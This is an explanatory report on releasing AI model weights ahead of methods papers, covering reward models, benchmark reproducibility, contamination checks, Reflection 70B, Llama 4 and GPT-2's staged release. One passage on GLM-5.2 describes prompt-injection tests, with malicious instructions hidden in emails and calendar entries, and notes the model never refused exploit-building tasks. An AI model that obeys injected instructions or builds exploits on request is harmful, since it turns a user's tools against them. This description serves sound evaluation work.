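# Releasing model weights before the documentation that lets others evaluate them

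## What is in a model release, and what does it mean to release the weights first?

A model release is the publication of a trained AI model, along with whatever its developer chooses to publish about it. The core of a release is the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and modify it by further training. Developers usually upload them to a model hub, a website from which other people download models. Hugging Face is the largest hub. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) estimates that one to two thousand new models are added there each day.

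Outsiders can't simply read from a model's weights how the developer made it, so they depend on documentation: a page describing the model, a paper on how the developer trained and tested it, and sometimes the code and data. Many developers publish the weights with a blog post and leave the paper for later. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) describes a "release by blogpost" strategy and reports that most of the previous year's open generative models first became public in a blog post or press release. The order of publication matters most for models that other developers use to train or judge their own systems.

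### The parts of a release

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a complete release, from the model's architecture to the code that prepared its training data. Someone judging a release from outside can manage with a shorter list, but it includes a safety report, which the framework does not list separately.

| Part | Question a user brings to it |
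|---|---|
| Weights | What does the model produce for a given input? |
| Configuration and tokenizer files | How does software load the model, and in what form does the model take text? |
| Licence | Which uses does the developer permit? |
| Model card | What is the model for, how did it score, and what are its known limits? |
| Announcement post | Which results does the developer put forward? |
| Methods paper | How did the developer train and test the model? |
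| Training code | Which exact steps and settings produced the weights? |
| Training data | What did the model learn from, and did it include any test questions? |
| Safety report | Which risks did the developer test for, and with what results? |

Gemma 4, a model family Google DeepMind released in April 2026, is a convenient example because it has most of these parts. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* is the Hugging Face page for the version with 31 billion parameters (individual weights). It has the licence, code for loading the model, a long model card, and links to the launch post and technical report.

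The configuration files record the model's shape, 60 layers in this case, so that software can assemble it correctly. The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, numbered fragments of words, from a vocabulary of about 262,000. A chat format marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Mistakes in these details can spoil a model's output. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the base and chat-tuned models end their output with different special markers, so anyone who trains either kind further has to add the right one.

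Google DeepMind released Gemma 3 under custom terms but has since moved to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. In *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka thinks this makes the conditions of use easier for many projects to evaluate. White and colleagues cite a count in which 64.67% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence.

Model cards vary widely in detail. The one for Gemma 4 has benchmark tables, sample code, intended uses and limitations. By contrast, orange101's *DeepRubric*, a Hugging Face repository with 32.8 gigabytes of files, had a 28-byte card three days after the upload, enough for only a line naming the licence.

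An announcement post gives the scores that the developer has picked. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse object that the usual comparison tables look like scientific results while leaving the developer free to choose both the rivals and the tests. The developer can also choose which version of its model to test. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote them. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a commentary on the release, pointed out that Meta had attributed the score in its own post to an "experimental chat version". Meta had not released that version, so people who downloaded Llama 4 got a different model from the one that was scored.

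Evaluators need a paper that explains the method. White and colleagues distinguish technical reports from research papers. A technical report covers a model's performance, use and implications, but may not give enough detail for anyone to reproduce the model. A research paper sets out methodology, results and analysis. Either can serve as a methods paper if it lets others judge the developer's claims.

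According to White and colleagues, developers withhold training data more often than any other part of a release. Without that data, outsiders have trouble ruling out contamination, an overlap between the training data and the test that can inflate a score. Google DeepMind's account of Gemma 4's pre-training covers the removal of test material in half a sentence. The safety notes on the model card list five categories of harmful content and report "minimal policy violations", but give no rates. A full safety report, which many developers call a system card, would include the tests and the figures.

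### Four orders of release

A developer may publish the weights and paper together. On 27 January 2026, the American start-up Arcee AI began releasing Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model, and posted a detailed technical report on GitHub along with the weights (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*).

Gemma 4's weights, by contrast, came out before its paper. *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026) announced on 2 April that the model was available to Google's cloud customers. By 6 April, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis had published scores for four sizes of the model (*Gemma 4*, 2026). The technical report came out in July. The documentation delay, which is the number of days between the weights' public release and the first methods paper or safety report, was therefore at least 90 days. A Berkeley team also released the weights of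 Starling, a 2023 reward model, before its paper.

Some developers publish the paper first. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) introduced the DeepSeek-GRM family of reward models on 3 April 2025 and promised in its abstract that the models "will be released and open-sourced". Until the weights followed, outsiders could examine the method but could not run the models to test the reported results. This was less risky than releasing the weights first, because nobody could yet build on the models either.

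Some releases never get a paper. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. Five months later, OSAI Index's *Llama 4*, an entry in a public database that grades the openness of AI models, recorded no preprint or peer-reviewed paper. The compilers found an adequate model card but no disclosure of Meta's fine-tuning data beyond an assurance of its quality.

Five months after a release, an observer cannot tell whether a missing paper is late or will never be published, so any count of missing papers depends on the date of the count.

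The length of a documentation delay also doesn't measure how informative the documentation is. Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, a model with 952 billion parameters, on 14 July 2026. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about the launch, quoted the company's statement on training data, which listed public content from the open internet and "certain datasets" from third parties. That statement came without delay but was too vague to be of much use. Gemma 4's technical report came late, and it describes the pre-training data in a single sentence, which is less than the model card has. When the report arrived in July, it added a good deal about the models' architecture, hardware and compression, but almost nothing about their training data.

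### Open-weight and open-source

An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whether or not the developer has published anything else. In software, "open source" means that the licence lets anyone inspect, change and redistribute the source code. The term fits AI models awkwardly because weights are the product of training, and the nearest thing to their source is the training code and data. White and colleagues therefore separate completeness (which parts the developer has released) from openness (under what licences), since a model can have an open licence but no methods paper. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse surveyed more than 45 generative systems and found that many of those advertised as open source were "open weight" at best. They argue for grading each part of a release instead of sorting models into open and closed. The label also has legal consequences under the EU's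 AI Act, which has required developers to document general-purpose models since August 2025. As *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) explains, free open-source models without systemic risk need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

### What a reward model does

A reward model scores responses. Developers use one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. The reward model learns from a collection of these choices, called preference data, to predict which answer people would pick when no one has compared them. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers proposed the modern form of reward models as a tool for studying value alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. The reward model stands in for human judgement during training, so if it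 represents that judgement poorly, the system that learns from it will pursue something other than what people want.

The most common kind rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of response A and r(B) for the score of response B. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

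Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that a judge would choose A about 82% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. A score of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself and can't be meaningfully compared with a 2.0 from another reward model.

Training fits the scores to the preference data. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the response people chose. In the example, the penalty is about 0.20 if they chose A and about 1.70 if they chose B, in which case training raises B's score relative to A's. The scores therefore depend on who did the choosing, which answers they saw and what instructions they had, none of which is recorded in the weights.

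Developers usually take an ordinary language model and add a small layer that computes one number, the score, from the model's internal state, often at the last token. The tokenizer files matter partly because a user who leaves off the end marker may get a score from the wrong position. Other designs exist, such as DeepSeek-GRM, which writes principles and a critique before giving a score.

Other developers can use the scores in three ways. The first is reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second is output selection, which Lambert calls best-of-N sampling. The system generates several answers and returns the one with the highest score, so with the two responses above, the user would see only A. The third is data labelling. A developer can score a large pool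 of responses, then either mark the higher-scoring response in each pair as better and use the pairs as preference data for the next model, or fine-tune on only the top-scoring responses. The model card *DeepSeek GRM 16B* suggests evaluation, offline data collection and online reinforcement learning as applications.

The damage from an error in a reward model depends on how the model is used. For example, a reward model may overrate length because it learned from people who tended to pick the longer answer. In output selection, the error lasts only as long as the reward model stays in use, and a developer who notices it can switch to another. In reinforcement learning, the new model learns to give long answers and keeps doing so after the developer deletes the reward model. Through labelled data, the error can also reach people who download the dataset without knowing which model produced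 the labels.

### When use begins

Downloads start on the day of upload. *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026), an automated compilation from the hub's own counters, tracked 15 new releases between 16 June and 14 July 2026 and found 4.3 million downloads in 30 days, excluding copies in other repositories. The figure counts downloads rather than users, and the compilation covers prominent releases, so it is no guide to the typical upload, but it does show how soon use follows publication. White and colleagues write that developers of open models cannot withdraw access once they have given it.

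Outsiders can test the weights immediately, as Artificial Analysis did with Gemma 4, but questions about the training data or the people who supplied the preferences may have to wait for the methods paper. If the release is a reward model, other developers can train their own systems on its scores in the meantime. If the paper then describes a flaw in the preference data, they will have to check whether their models inherited it.

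## What can outsiders check from the weights alone, and what do they need the documentation for?

People who download a new model can measure almost anything that shows up in its output. They can learn less from the weights about how the developer made the model, and nothing about what else the developer tried. The table lists nine questions an evaluator is likely to have.

| Question | Do the weights answer it? | What the developer can add |
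|---|---|---|
| How does the model do on a new test? | They suffice | The settings behind the published scores |
| What does it refuse to answer? | They suffice | Which refusals are intentional |
| What biases does it have? | They help | Known biases and their likely causes |
| Which existing model did the developer start from? | They help | The exact checkpoint |
| What did the developer train it on? | They do not help, apart from passages the model has memorised | The data, or a description of it |
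| Did the training data include test questions? | They help | The results of a search for overlaps |
| What prompt format does it need? | They help | The template and settings from training |
| What is it for? | They do not help | Intended uses, and uses to avoid |
| Which of the developer's own tests went badly? | They do not help | All the results, including those for unreleased versions |

### What running the model can show

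Anyone with the weights can repeat a published test. Epoch AI's *Self-reported GPQA* compares developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with Epoch AI's own. For Llama 4 Maverick, Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch AI got 67%, a gap of one standard error. For DeepSeek R1, the figures were 71.5% and 71.7%.

Sometimes the gap between reported and re-tested scores is much wider. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-tested several mathematics models with the same prompts, grading software and sampling budget. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, Open-RS3-1.5B fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, while DAPO-Qwen-32B gained 1.6 points. The random seed and sampling settings alone can move an AIME score by three to five points, so a small gap is not a sign of exaggeration. Prompt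 templates and dataset versions can move the score by several more points, and Tu and colleagues note that model cards often omit the exact versions.

The same weights can perform differently on different companies' servers. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes Artificial Analysis's comparison of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at several hosting companies. Scores on the 2025 AIME varied surprisingly from host to host, even though the testers averaged 32 runs at each. Outsiders can measure how well a model works on a particular setup, but they need the developer's settings to explain why a published score was different.

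Outsiders can easily count a model's refusals. Tu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, left 2,492 questions in a factual quiz unanswered. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model of the same size that DeepSeek built from the same family, left 76 unanswered. Both models got about 17.5% right on the questions that both attempted, so the reasoning model wasn't better informed. Outsiders can't tell from these counts whether DeepSeek wanted the model to guess more.

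Finding biases takes more guesswork, because an evaluator has to think of a bias before testing for it. In *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, the model card for the Berkeley reward model, Zhu, Frick and colleagues warn that the model probably shares GPT-4's preferences, including those for longer responses and certain formats. GPT-4 supplied the rankings in the preference data. A user who has read the warning can pad a short answer with repetition and check whether its score rises. Other users might well discover the same bias, since length is obvious to check, but they would have trouble tracing it to GPT-4.

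### Reading a score from a reward model

When a user gives an ordinary language model the wrong prompt format, the output often looks odd. A reward model returns a number whatever the input, so a mistake is easier to miss.

Starling shows how much depends on the details. Zhu and colleagues took Llama 2 7B Chat, removed its last layer, and attached one that produces a single number at each token. Their sample code then works as follows:

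1. The user puts the prompt and response into Llama 2's chat format, with an end marker after the response.
2. The tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. If there are more than 2,048, it drops the excess from the beginning. If there are fewer, it fills the remaining places with padding, for which the code uses the tokenizer's "unknown" token.
3. The model computes a number at every token.
4. The code finds the first padding token, steps back one place, and returns the number there. If there is no padding, it returns the number at the last token.

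Llama 2 processes text from left to right, so the number at any token depends only on the text up to that point. The number at the end marker is the right one to use because the marker comes after the whole conversation.

Suppose a conversation has 2,500 tokens. The sample code drops the first 452 and scores the rest, including the end of the response. If a user's tokenizer drops the last 452 instead, the score is for an incomplete response.

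Choosing the wrong padding token can do more damage. Some reward models use the end marker as padding, so a user might reasonably try the same with Starling. But the sample conversation on the model card also has an end marker after the user's question. The code would treat that marker as padding and return a score computed before the response begins, so every response to that question would get the same score.

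A wrong template has a less predictable effect. The model receives text in a form it did not see in training, and nobody can tell from the score alone how far off it is. The code also loads Starling's weights with an option that ignores missing parts, so an incomplete download could produce scores without an error message.

The sample code is therefore important documentation, and its first version had mistakes. The file history of berkeley-nest's *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, the repository that holds the weights, includes a correction that a user called amitness submitted soon after the release, titled "Fix issues in sample code: Invalid reward_tokenizer and issue in returning scores". The card's current code defines the tokenizer and returns the scores, but it still calls a mathematics library that it never imports, and leaves the device and batch size undefined. Those omissions at least stop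 the program. A user can't check choices that cause no error, such as the truncation side, against the training code, because the card only says that code will come later.

### Settings that change a reward model's results

RewardBench is a widely used test of reward models. Its makers also offer a tool that measures how often a reward model agrees with the labels in any set of preference data. In 2024 a user of this tool reported that the results for one reward model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, changed with the batch size (the number of examples the software processes at once), which should make no difference. Agreement was 42.9% with a batch size of one, 47.6% with two and 48.0% with three.

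Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes how the search for the cause turned up several faults in other people's models and software. When the testers ran five copies of one text through a reward model based on DeBERTa, an older type of language model, they got five different scores, from −1.98 to −2.74, with no warning. The tokenizer of a Mistral-based reward model cut off the end marker of long texts, so the software had no proper place to read the score. Many developers had also configured their reward models to produce several outputs when users expected one.

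The chat template also affected the results. With the correct template, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost agreed with the labels 45.2% to 46.1% of the time, depending on batch size, compared with 46.5% to 47.9% with the wrong one. A user who chose the template that scored higher would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

Those figures are also puzzling because a model that guessed at random would agree half the time. The model's name ends in "cost", so its developers may have intended high scores to indicate worse responses. If so, low agreement is not a fault. A user with only the weights would have to find out by experiment whether a high score is good or bad.

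The testers reduced the variation by turning off truncation and moving the padding to the left, but Interconnects still gives an expected error of 1–3% for most results. It suggests that reward models with a wide margin between good and bad responses should be steadier, but its own figures give this little support. A strong model with an average margin of 2.6 went from 76.4% to 77.6% as the batch size rose from 1 to 20, and an older one with a margin of 0.8 went from 59.0% to 60.0%. Each is a net change of about ten verdicts out of 985. The settings could therefore account for a difference of a point or two between reward models in a comparison like this.

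### Looking for test questions in the weights

Models memorise some of their training data, so evaluators can look for contamination by giving a model the first part of a test question and letting it continue. If it produces the missing words exactly, the question was probably in its training data.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) applied this method to Alibaba's Qwen models, cutting questions off at 40%, 60% and 80% of their length. One of the tests was MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems. Given the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accurately completed more than half of them. Given the first 80%, it answered 63.8% of the problems correctly.

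Tu and colleagues repeated the experiment with more models. Given 80% of each question, three Qwen models answered between 58% and 60% of MATH-500 correctly, against 2.8% for a Llama 3 model. On the 2025 AIME, a much newer test, none of the four got above 3.3%. The contrast between the two tests is weaker evidence than the word-for-word completions, because AIME problems are harder and a model might fail them even with the full text. Tu and colleagues also checked whether Qwen models are simply good at finishing questions. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B completed 23.1% of the questions exactly and the Llama model 19.9%, a much smaller advantage for Qwen than on mathematics.

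A clean result is much weaker evidence. As Tu and colleagues acknowledge, the method can miss training data that has the same content as a test in different words. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on test questions and then tried ten ways of detecting this contamination. Brief reinforcement learning made detection harder, yet the models kept much of the inflation in their scores. When they contaminated models that could already reason, almost every method, including one that looks for verbatim completions, did little better than guessing.

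With only the weights, an outsider can sometimes show that a model has seen a test, but can't show that it hasn't. If the developer publishes the training data, anyone can search it directly, which is how test overlap was found in the Skywork reward models' preference data. Otherwise, only the developer can search it.

### Reflection 70B

In early September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the American start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, calling it the world's top open-source model. He said it was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, trained on synthetic data from another start-up, Glaive, to detect and correct its own mistakes.

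The claim lasted about a day. According to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud* (2024), Artificial Analysis ran MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and found that Reflection did no better than the older Llama 3 70B and significantly worse than Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when the team uploaded the weights. Meanwhile, somebody compared the weights with Meta's and posted the results on GitHub, which suggested that Reflection came from Llama 3. Further training usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so they should be closest to those of the model it was trained from.

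Shumer uploaded a replacement. Its model card, *ref_70_e3*, calls it "the new, working version", repeats the claim to be the top open-source model, and names Llama 3.1 as the base. It also says the dataset and a brief report will follow "next week". A bot later added poor results from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard to the page. The new upload scored 62.9% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with the 90.1% Shumer had announced. It scored zero on a set of hard mathematics problems, but that may be because the model put its final answers inside special tags, and Shumer's team had extracted the answers from the tags before grading them.

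A Hugging Face employee with the username clem proposed editing the model card to remove the claim that the model was the top one, the chart of scores and the statement that the team had checked for contamination. The proposal's title was *update the model card to reflect the non-reproducibility of benchmarks*.

Artificial Analysis also tested a private version that HyperWrite made available over the internet. It did better than the download but not as well as the announcement had claimed, and the testers said they could not verify what they were testing. Some users suspected that the service was forwarding their questions to Claude, Anthropic's model. Sahil Chaudhary, the founder of Glaive, denied this but admitted that the scores he had given Shumer "haven't been reproducible so far".

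Chaudhary published a post-mortem in early October, with weights, training data, training scripts and evaluation code. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives both sets of scores:

| Test | Announced in September | Post-mortem in October |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval | 91% | 89.02% |
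| MATH | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Chaudhary blamed a bug in the evaluation code, which mishandled responses from an outside service and inflated some scores, including those on MATH and GSM8K. According to The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024), Shumer conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

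Not everyone accepted the explanation. Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, objected that Chaudhary claimed to have reproduced all but two of the scores when at least four had changed. A Reddit user pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that matched the explanation. Shumer could have prevented that doubt by publishing a hash of the tested files in September, which would have let anyone check whether October's weights were the ones that had produced the original scores. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

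Outsiders needed only the weights to show that the released model did not perform as advertised. They had to wait a month for the evaluation code to find out why, and even then they couldn't be sure which model Chaudhary had originally tested.

### Llama 4 Maverick

People could download Llama 4 Maverick, but the LMArena score Meta advertised belonged to an unreleased chat version. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives that score in a bullet point that otherwise promotes the downloadable model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the chat version was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 head-to-head results and added the released Maverick to the leaderboard. That version ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. In Meta's defence,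 heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental.

People noticed the substitution because they could compare the released model with the one on the leaderboard. They could not have learned from the weights how many other versions Meta had tried. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million LMArena comparisons and identified 27 private variants that Meta was testing in a single month before the release. LMArena allowed selected developers to withdraw scores, so the public saw only the scores those developers chose to keep.

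This matters even if every score is measured fairly. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues found the same kind of inflation in simulations and in an experiment with their own models. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose in the paper.

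### A minimum record for a reward model

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for reports on reasoning models. It includes the number of attempts per question, results from at least three random seeds, and at least one test that shows no sign of contamination. For a reward model, the facts that outsiders can't reliably recover would fit on a page:

- the exact checkpoint the developer started from, and a hash of the released files
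- where the prompts and responses in the preference data came from, who or what judged them, and under which instructions
- which tests the developer searched for in that data, how, and what the search found
- the template, tokenizer, maximum length and truncation side in training, the token at which to read the score, and whether higher is better
- the uses the developer had in mind, and any known biases
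- the checkpoint, code and settings behind each published score, and how many other versions the developer tested, with their results

The Starling card covers a good part of this in a few paragraphs. Zhu and colleagues name the starting model and the preference data, explain GPT-4's role, warn about its preferences and supply code for reading the score. They report no search for test questions and no results for other versions. The card is confusing about permitted use. It offers an Apache 2.0 licence on condition that nobody uses the model to compete with OpenAI, but later restricts the model to non-commercial use.

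## Why do developers release weights before the report, and is there a good case for it?

Developers tend to promise a paper without explaining why it isn't ready, as Shumer did with Reflection 70B, so outsiders have had to infer most of the reasons from the developers' circumstances.

### Reasons developers have stated

Developers have said more about why they publish so little documentation than about why they publish it late. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it left details of the model's size, hardware and training data out of the technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", as VentureBeat reported. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private, so it was not defending the release of weights before documentation, but developers of open-weight models also have rivals who would read a methods paper closely.

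With GPT-2, a language model it released in stages during 2019, OpenAI came closer to saying that it wanted feedback. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, published that August and revised in November, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that OpenAI wanted to learn from the smaller versions before deciding about the larger ones. But the methods paper had been out since February, so OpenAI was seeking feedback on the release, not on a draft of the paper.

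### Reasons outsiders infer

The pace of releases is probably the main reason, because a developer that waits may never get to call its model the best available. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Thirty days after GLM-5.2's release, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity tests. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. If Z.ai had held GLM-5.2 for three months to finish a paper, it would have released a model that its own successor had already overtaken.

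Peer review takes longer still. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites the model card for DeepSeek-R1, dated 20 January 2025, and the *Nature* paper on it, dated 17 September, 240 days later. That delay can't excuse a developer who has published nothing, because developers can post a preprint without waiting for a journal, as DeepSeek did in January.

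Writing even a preprint takes time from the people who would otherwise be working on the next model, and a small team may have nobody else to do it.

Developers may also fear what a paper would reveal about their data. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, meaning that Z.ai had trained it on their output. Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Whether or not the suggestion is true, the risk of such accusations gives developers a reason to say little about training data. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, accept that competitive advantage and privacy can also justify withholding some parts of a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open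 releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data, but this finding doesn't show which motive was responsible. Legal caution also explains a vague paper better than a late one, since a developer can publish on time and leave the data out.

### The case for weights first

CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 is a good example of what outsiders can do with the weights. Its staff downloaded them from Hugging Face and ran the model on their own cloud servers, without sending any questions to Z.ai. They tested three areas in which Z.ai had reported no benchmark results:

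- **Cyber capability.** GLM-5.2 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.
- **Agent security.** CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, documents and calendar entries that the model was handling for a user. None of the 31 publicly known attacks succeeded, although attacks that CAISI developed for the purpose did better.
- **Safeguards.** The model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. On ten tasks that involved building working exploits step by step, it never refused.

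CAISI also checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private CAISI test, which Z.ai could not have trained on, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with about 60% for the older Opus 4.6.

The testers still needed some documentation. They used the settings Z.ai recommended and a prompt from its Hugging Face page. Without that prompt, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. To check their setup, they reproduced two of Z.ai's published results. They also had to work out which numerical precision Z.ai used for its customers. All of this would fit in a model card, so the example supports releasing weights before a full paper, but not before basic instructions.

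If the developer had released a paper without weights, outsiders would have had to rely on results from tests the developer chose. DeepSeek's technical report on V4 Pro put the model roughly level with American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026) ran tests it had committed to in advance, some private, and found the model comparable to one about eight months old. CAISI also has an interest in the result, because it is a US agency measuring the lead of American companies over Chinese ones. With the weights public, people who distrust either side can run their own tests.

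Access through a developer's own service is a partial substitute for having the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 that way for the first few days and planned to release the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The testers from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran only some of their cyber tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once it had the weights.

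Early testing can also improve the paper, because developers who are still writing it can correct a score that nobody else can reproduce or add a warning about a bias that users have found. amitness's correction to Starling's sample code is a small example.

Critics can object that all these benefits come from having the weights and none from having the paper late, so outsiders would be better off getting both on the same day. Supporters can reply that a same-day release has to wait for whichever part is slower, usually the paper, and that nobody outside can test anything in the meantime. Critics can answer that the developer could give the weights to a few trusted testers while it finishes writing. But the developer would then choose the testers, and some developers might not choose their toughest critics. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that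 some major developers of open models do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and even put legal or technical obstacles in their way.

### The case for documentation first

Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a model hub can delete its copy, which stops many casual users, but determined ones can find the files elsewhere or keep their own copies. Developers who build on the model inherit its flaws. The original developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. A paper is much easier to correct, which is a reason to publish it before releasing the weights.

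Tse and colleagues recommend releasing detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data alongside the weights. Some of them work for Z.ai, which releases open weights itself.

Defenders of releasing weights first can point out that publishing the paper promptly doesn't make the weights any easier to recall. The order matters only if the documentation, or the work of preparing it, would have changed someone's decision. For example, a developer might find something alarming during the safety tests and hold the model back, or a user might read about the preference data and choose a different reward model.

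People also disagree about how much harm must be shown before anyone should slow a release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises a 2024 report in which the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and advised building the capacity to monitor them. Özcan and colleagues reply that the lack of a catastrophe so far does not prove safety, and that by the time clear evidence of harm arrives it may be too late to act.

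People adopt new models without waiting for evidence. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to Özcan and colleagues. Users can wait for the paper, but a developer choosing a component this week has to compare what is available now.

The last argument is that a developer has less reason to finish the paper once attention has moved on. This is plausible, particularly when a new model arrives every two months, but the evidence is thin. Llama 4 still had no paper after five months, and nobody outside Meta knows whether fading interest was the cause. DeepSeek, however, took R1 through peer review long after the excitement over its launch. A company that has already had its publicity may have no reason to finish a paper, though researchers who want academic credit still do.

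### GPT-2, where the paper came first

When OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper in February 2019, it released only the smallest of the model's four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the other three over the next nine months.

| 2019 | Largest version available | What else OpenAI published |
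|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | First account of the staged release |
| November | 1.5 billion | Revised account and a detector for GPT-2's text |

The delay gave OpenAI time to gather evidence between releases. It signed up four research partners, including teams at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute. The Cornell team asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it.

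That result is hard to interpret because the danger may never have been great, or the delay may have helped. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not easily observe the most skilled groups, such as those working for governments.

Critics objected when OpenAI withheld its full language model. EFF, the American digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment, and that independent researchers could not investigate those risks without the model. It wanted OpenAI to give academics the full version. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued that withholding the model was unnecessary for safety and would hinder research. A reply in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, challenged the assumption that wider access to AI is always good.

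Other critics doubted that the delay could work. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) estimated that anyone could train an equivalent model in a month for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. OpenAI had released its code and described how to assemble the data. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and was somewhat encouraged that none had released a full-sized version. Later that month, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University released one and argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy.

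Publishing the paper first was also irreversible, because OpenAI could withhold its own weights but could not stop others from using the method to train their own models. Withholding the weights offered protection only while replication was expensive, and the price fell quickly. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that the cost of training a model of that class had fallen to about $20.

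Z.ai tried a much shorter delay in 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" during training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published scores on two hacking benchmarks in the meantime and gave vetted security partners access. Two weeks allows some testing, but CAISI took a month to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2.

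### Reward models and highly capable models

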